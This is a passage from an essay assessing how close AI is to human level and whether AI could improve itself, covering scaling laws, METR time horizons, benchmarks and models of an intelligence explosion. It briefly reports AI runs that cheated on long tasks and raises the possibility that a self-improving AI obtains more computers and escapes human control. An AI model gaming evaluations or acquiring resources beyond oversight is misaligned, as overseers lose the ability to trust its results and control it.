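The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion fragments, which gives a loss of 1.99. Its successor Chinchilla used about the same compute but had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, which gives a loss of 1.94.

Both formulas are smooth curves, with no sudden change at human level or at any other point. But they predict loss, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can add or write a contract.

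### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that many skills don't improve smoothly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump, but at about 10²³ FLOP. On 14 other tasks, a version of Google's PaLM did better than guessing while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, even though PaLM had fewer weights and had used less compute. Even in these early results, the supposed thresholds differed between models.

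Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole answer right |
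|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 50% accuracy per step, a model has about a 90% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so a partly developed skill would usually look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. Improvement was smooth when they measured how far each answer was from the right one, rather than whether it matched exactly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses. The researchers could also produce jumps in networks that process images by choosing a strict enough measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes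 the same contrast between jumps in exact-match scores and a predictable power law in the underlying probabilities.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a real case much like the table. It tested 19 models on multi-step reasoning problems. Those with less training compute scored near zero, and those with more did far better. The researchers then scored each step separately and used the weaker models' results to predict how the five best would do. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only for the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Division isn't a skill that only large models have, so the most likely explanation is that the weaker models' mistakes accumulated before they reached the last step.

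Some jumps remain when the scoring changes, however. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who plotted performance against loss instead of size. On certain tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the same network is trained several times with different random starting weights, the results can fall into two clusters, one with a skill and one without it. The average over many copies would then rise smoothly even if individual copies jump.

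Sheng Lu and colleagues object instead that the supposed new abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This may well explain where a skill comes from, but models can still solve problems they couldn't before.

This research gives no evidence of a single threshold at which general intelligence appears, but it does show that particular skills can appear abruptly. The multiplication in the table is more than an artifact of scoring, because a lot of real work is also all-or-nothing. A tax return with nine correct steps out of ten, for example, is wrong. Steady progress on each step can therefore take a machine from useless to useful at a whole job quite quickly.

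How much warning people get depends on what they measure. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute, but it had to know which problems to test. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic difficulty that AI has no scale like a thermometer's, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Without one, nobody can say whether a new model's ability, as opposed to its score on some test, has risen by a lot or a little.

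### The same ability gets cheaper

A threshold stated in FLOP also falls over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a skill that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training would take about 1.6 × 10²³ four years later, a sixty-fourth as much.

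Using a trained model has become cheaper too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. Estimates vary widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder set.

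Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies, so they don't measure computation directly. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Consumer cards hadn't become as powerful as data centres in that time, so most of the catching up must have come from better models.

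This weakens any forecast that assumes human-level intelligence requires a fixed amount of computation and predicts when hardware will supply it. The amount needed may be far higher than today's, but it is falling.

### Where to draw the line

Machines have passed a version of Turing's test, the oldest test of human-level intelligence. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from person after five minutes of questions. A machine that fooled judges 30% of the time would meet that standard. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it used the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet slang. Without the persona, they picked GPT-4.5 36% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

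These results reflect the judges as much as the machines. ELIZA mostly turns a person's own words into questions, yet it came close to Turing's 30%. Longer tests would be more demanding, such as the one set out in a 2002 bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. Machines can also pass for human in narrow ways that have little to do with intelligence. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, American adults can pick out images from AI models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, down from 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney.

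Graded definitions avoid the need for a single pass mark. The 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues has four levels above "emerging", which compare a system with skilled adults:

- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile
- virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than everyone

They rate narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold was already superhuman at predicting protein shapes, while ChatGPT was only emerging as a general system. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. That's a large gain in about two and a half years, but a system can score well despite a serious gap. The ten abilities count equally, so a system with full marks on nine and no long-term memory would score 90%.

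Hassabis has suggested a much harder test. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Current models can't be tested this way because their training text covers relativity. A model trained from scratch on old text would have little to learn from. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a small one, Ranke-4B, on about 80 billion fragments of text from before 1913, 450 times fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3. If such a model failed the test, nobody would know whether the method or the shortage of text was to blame.

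The test also sets a strange standard for human-level intelligence, because almost every human would fail it. It is useful because it tests the ability to find a new way of looking at a problem, which most exams don't measure. A machine that passed would have demonstrated that ability, but it might still be unable to run a small office.

When IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked experts when computers would be as capable as the brain, Brooks changed the question to ask about machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. Ruchir Puri of IBM thought that matching a brain also required caring and empathy. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that computers were already far better than brains at arithmetic and memory, but not at reading and reasoning about new situations. Marcus's answer is the most useful for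 judging present systems, because it compares computers with humans one ability at a time.

### How long a task a machine can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. It isn't how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish faster than people do.

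METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, it has to estimate the time. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that amounts to:

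chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's time horizons for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. These figures imply that b is 2/3. The same curve gives 94% success on tasks that take a person 11 minutes and 20% on tasks that take 96 hours. Extending it to 99% success gives a horizon of only 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one properly, but the calculation shows how much the horizon depends on the reliability a job requires.

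The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks METR had.

METR therefore added much longer tasks in its November update, which is described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), from the technology news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from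 2019 to 2025.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Cheating also complicates the estimates. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

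METR's update also included tasks that a computer can't check. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

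Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times are new to them, as a freelancer would be on the first day of a job. An employee who knows the project would often be much faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much difference this makes by tracking what happens when the company's researchers give their own work to coding agents. Of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore around two or three hours,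 less than a tenth of the working week in METR's results.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the same models' 80% horizons and finds that estimates based on METR's method are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For September's best models, extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes by OpenAI's figure and 9 minutes by Google's.

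Naam's comparison is somewhat harsh. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from general benchmark scores, not something METR measured, and some of the tasks researchers gave the agents may have been impossible. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hide progress. But these are serious models doing the work their makers most want done. Their success rate doubled in seven months but stayed below half, which fits neither the view that AI is stuck nor the view that it can already replace the researchers.

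### Software that people would accept

Code can pass its tests and still create work for the people who maintain it. In 2025, METR evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use as it stood. Problems included missing documentation and inadequate tests.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, accounts for this by grading changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the program. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two tests used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that can write acceptable code about half the time is useful, although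 someone has to review its work to find the acceptable changes.

### Mathematics, physics and unfamiliar puzzles

In mathematics, the best systems have surpassed nearly all people. FrontierMath is a set of original problems whose answers a computer can check. Specialists wrote its hardest level, Tier 4, to resemble research. The record on Tier 4 was 19% in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model.

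AI now solves not only exam problems, which have known answers, but also problems that nobody had solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. One was a Navier–Stokes problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Some 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That equals about a century of nonstop work by a single agent, and no human team could have worked through the details in four days. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

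Theoretical physics looks similar, at least for well-defined problems. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, for less than $3 each on average. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. This is expert-level calculation, but someone had already chosen each question and stated it precisely. To pass Hassabis's test, a machine would have to do that too.

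Models may do well on a subject because they have read a lot about it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to rule this out. Each puzzle shows a few examples of how coloured grids change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, uses small video games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal as well as the rules, and their score depends on how many moves they take compared with people. When it came out in March, ordinary people could complete all the games and the leading models scored below 1%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% within the year.

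This was a real advance, but part of the jump came from how the test was scored and run. The score squares the ratio of a person's moves to the model's, so a model that needs twice as many moves as a person to finish a level gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, says that GPT-6 Astra ran with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran without it. The test's organisers called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning, but not proof of general intelligence. For only a matter of months, ARC-AGI-3 was the strongest simple demonstration of something that most people could do and machines couldn't.

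### Paid work and physical work

Freelance projects are closer to an ordinary job. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compared the AI's work with the person's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

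Models have improved a great deal since then. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete long computer tasks using the screen, mouse and keyboard, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried the model on its own practical work and counted it among the first "fully capable AI Engineers". It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AGI is here.

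Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in November. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's standards are demanding, and its tasks are only a small sample of office work, but the results fit OpenAI's records better than they fit Brockman's statement.

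In physical work, robots are far more reliable with models trained for the specific job than with general-purpose language models. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and tested them on ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. *The bitter lesson for robotics* (Import AI, 2026) describes a specialised system that folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate over 778 folds. A person can learn to fold shirts in an afternoon and also hold an office job, but no single machine can yet do both.

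### Why there is no single date

Moravec remarked in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained that seeing and moving feel easy to people because their ancestors evolved those skills over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly. Machines have a different history, so there is no reason to expect the same tasks to be hard for them.

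Training by trial and error adds to the unevenness, because a computer can check proofs and programs millions of times. Newsroom America contrasts this with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm. Ability also varies within one profession. In OpenAI's internal results, its agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. Gaps in design matter too, such as the frozen weights that keep a model from learning a job as a new employee would.

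METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In 2025, it found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings. If the horizon for computer use doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a given length two years after the horizon for software does, and if it doubles every seven months, almost four years after. Raising the success rate on tasks of the same length from 50% to 80% takes about three more doublings, or another 11 months at the faster rate.

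So people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether machines have reached human level. Machines reached it in 2025 if the test is a five-minute conversation. They had passed most experts on well-posed problems in mathematics and physics by late 2026, but they do not yet match people over a week of ordinary employment. If the definition requires every intellectual task, machines will meet it only when they acquire the last ability, and by then they will probably have been far better than people at most other tasks for years.

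## Second hurdle, part two: whether machines can improve themselves without limit

Good's intelligence explosion is a loop in which each new machine designs the next, and each step may take less time than the last because the designer has improved. Good could only imagine this loop, but a small part of it now exists. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write programs and a computer tests them. It found a way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, so Gemini helped cut the total training time of its own successors by 1%.

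A 1% saving doesn't cause an intelligence explosion. Whether such gains could ever cause one depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, compared with how quickly the machine gets better at finding them.

### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a fixed amount of computing. Let E be the total research effort spent on it so far, and assume that:

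S = E^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times quality (S) doubles each time total effort (E) doubles. If r is 2, doubling total effort doubles quality twice, while if r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple to double quality once.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, at a rate proportional to S. When S doubles, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. So:

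time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes eight months, which is Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, the next three go like this:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 5.7 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Third | 4 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| Fourth | 2.8 months | 8 months | 64 months |

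With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings ends after about 27 months. With r = 1, progress is exponential at a constant rate. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so quality rises by the same amount every month. The threshold for an explosion is therefore r = 1.

The assumption that research speeds up in proportion to S is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in numerical form. It is a reasonable starting point, because software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But twice as many researchers may do less than twice as much research, since they duplicate one another's work, though they may do more if they are also cleverer.

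No program can be infinitely efficient, so r can't stay above 1 for ever and any explosion would eventually level off. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated how far it would go once AI could do all the research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen within one year, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

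### Naam's single doubling

Naam was arguing against an intelligence explosion long before he criticised METR's charts. His reason, given in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, is that interesting problems seldom scale linearly. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since chemists began using computers in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't simulate most molecules exactly. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work for a problem twice the size.

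Suppose that designing intelligence is similar, so that difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence one is aiming for. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 41% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The successor could manage only a 19% improvement, the next one 9%, and so on. Multiplied together, the gains come to:

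2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

The AI's intelligence doubles once and then stops growing.

Naam's numbers follow if every generation has the same amount of time and starts its design from nothing. In practice, researchers build on what their predecessors found. If effort accumulates, difficulty that grows with the square corresponds to r = 0.5 in the model above, and quality keeps rising at a steady rate with no ceiling. Naam is right that this case produces no runaway, but his limit of one doubling comes from the extra assumptions about time and starting point.

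In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern also disputes the assumption that each generation has a fixed amount of computing. That makes sense for an AI confined to a single computer, but an intelligent system could obtain more computers or take longer. Gwern further thinks that Naam is wrong to make endless acceleration the standard. A runaway train escapes its operators' control even though it doesn't accelerate for ever, and machine intelligence could likewise level off well beyond human control.

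Gwern has several other objections to the argument from complexity. Hard problems often have good approximate solutions. By 2007, for example, programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Two systems can also face the same steep increase in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster than the other. Finally, a world-class human Go player takes more than 15 years to train, but a company can copy a trained program onto as many machines as it owns.

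A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so each extra neuron apparently adds less than the one before, but humans have still transformed the planet. This rough comparison suggests that advanced AI could have a large effect despite diminishing returns. It doesn't show that machines would improve themselves quickly. Human brains took millions of years to evolve, and a machine that has to keep acquiring hardware can improve only as fast as people build that hardware.

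### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's answers

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, made six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville examined them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018). He agreed that a singularity isn't certain but considered it more likely than Walsh did.

Walsh first argues that faster hardware alone won't make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. The argument seems right about dogs, but it matters less for a machine that can already do research, because running it faster would produce more research.

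Walsh also doubts that human level is a tipping point, and thinks that people confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to do it. A program that plays Go brilliantly can't write a better Go program. Yampolskiy replies to both points that designing AI is one of the tasks people do, so a machine that matched people at every task could also do the research that produced it. In 2017 this was hypothetical. Language models now write machine-learning code, so Walsh's distinction is less of a barrier than it was, although writing code is only part of research.

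Three of Walsh's arguments are about limits. If each improvement is half the size of the last, even infinitely many of them add up to a finite gain. The laws of physics may cap intelligence. And exponential growth in computing power helps little with problems whose difficulty also grows exponentially. For instance, if every extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items.

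Yampolskiy accepts that limits exist but sees no reason for them to be near human ability. People face the same mathematical limits and get by with approximations, and a machine could use better ones. This seems correct, but it doesn't settle how fast machines would improve. A machine that took centuries to approach a distant limit would not cause an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's case

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more empirical argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against the idea that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He holds that such an extraordinary claim about growth needs strong evidence, and that the evidence from other technologies counts against it.

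Much of it is about ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Each researcher achieved far less, but r was still well above 1. Density doubled about 21 times over those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. Progress was steady rather than accelerating because the number of researchers grew slowly. If that number had doubled with each doubling of chip density, progress would have accelerated sharply under the model.

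The same calculation helps explain Naam's favourite counterexample, Intel. The company used its own chips to design better ones for decades, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Faster chips helped with only part of the work, while human engineers, who didn't get faster, did the rest.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is more troublesome. Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If AI does a share a of the research work s times faster, the whole goes faster by:

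1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ s)

If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, research as a whole goes only five times as fast. The usual reply is that this share will rise as AI takes over more kinds of work. That is plausible for writing and analysis, but much less so for waiting for a training run to finish or a factory to deliver chips.

Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that steady gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting had taken exponential increases in computing power. How discouraging this is depends on the effect of those gains, and in chess a steady rise in rating can make human players uncompetitive within a few years. In one of Gwern's examples, the chess program Komodo had a rating 476 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. With that lead, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the points in a game and, if there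 were no draws, to win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and colleagues' doubling time of eight months amounts to 1.5 doublings of quality per year. If total research effort on language models doubled once a year over the same period, r was 1.5. If effort doubled every eight months, r was 1. Nobody has an accurate count of the effort, and it is unclear whom to include. An engineer at a chip company and an academic who publishes a useful trick both contribute something.

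Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho, then all at Epoch AI, produced some of the few published estimates of r. They found an r of about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep detailed records of their tests. At that value, each doubling would take 19% longer than the one before. Epoch's estimate for image recognition was about 1.4, which would make each doubling 18% shorter than the last. Davidson and Houlden chose 1.2 as their central estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

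These estimates are too uncertain to settle which side of the threshold AI is on. They come from periods when people did the research while their computers grew in number and speed. Some of the progress attributed to researchers therefore came from their hardware.

### Whether scarce computing caps the loop

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as people. A laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips would soon have a long queue of untested ideas. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a rough formula for the trade-off:

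research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With the stock of chips fixed, ten times as much labour gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. If labour is proportional to S, the ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/r − 0.55), and the threshold for an explosion rises from r = 1 to about r = 1.8. At r = 1.4, Epoch's figure for image recognition, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last. The feedback loop would still speed up progress, but it wouldn't cause an explosion unless the supply of chips grew too.

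Even this formula may be optimistic, because it lets labour make up for any shortage of chips. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. If it is below 1, adding labour without adding chips can speed up research only up to a limit. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the weights stayed the same, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2.

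In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using a decade of data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, chips and researchers were good substitutes. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as models grow, the two were close to perfect complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies and the result depends on the model, so the study can't settle the question.

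The same year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations behind a supposed 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that improve efficiency more in larger models, notably the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. This suggests that a good part of past software progress depended on growth in hardware, and that progress might slow if developers had to work with the chips they already had.

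People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers get more from each experiment. They choose more promising ideas, notice a failing run sooner and learn more from small models. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. How much this helps is hard to estimate from data on human researchers, because they have never had a thousand hours to think about each hour of experiment.

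### Trials with programmers

If AI were speeding up AI research a lot, we would expect it to speed up ordinary programming too. In early 2025, METR ran what was for a long time the most careful test of whether it does. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

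These developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined experiments at three companies with 4,867 developers and found that those using an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. According to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a later METR study with newer tools found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and the true effect was probably larger. By then many developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR couldn't run a proper randomised trial.

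The 2025 trial still shows that people judge their own speed badly. This matters because many of the higher figures from AI companies are based on staff's own estimates.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, works out what this might mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by the square root of the increase in code:

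8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the model assumes. But new code may be worth less than old code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they used AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many for comparable tasks. Correcting for that, and for AI helping most with unimportant code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before, some of them barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree.

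If researchers got 2.8 times as much done, the company would progress only about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55) by Greenblatt's formula, because experiments still need chips. Doubling the pace of research would take researchers who were 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic's staff have given higher figures. In a March 2026 survey, their median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and concluded that a survey of its staff provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

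Anthropic was more cautious than its staff. In April it estimated that the acceleration was well below a doubling and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the August document, Anthropic accepted that the true figure might plausibly be above 2.

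### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from August to October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

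METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Either the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier work.

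AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's own contribution. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use a technique invented by people to work through a problem in text before answering. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. METR likewise thinks that other causes contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

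The AI Futures Project turned METR's figures into an estimate of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7, meaning that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times its historical pace. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

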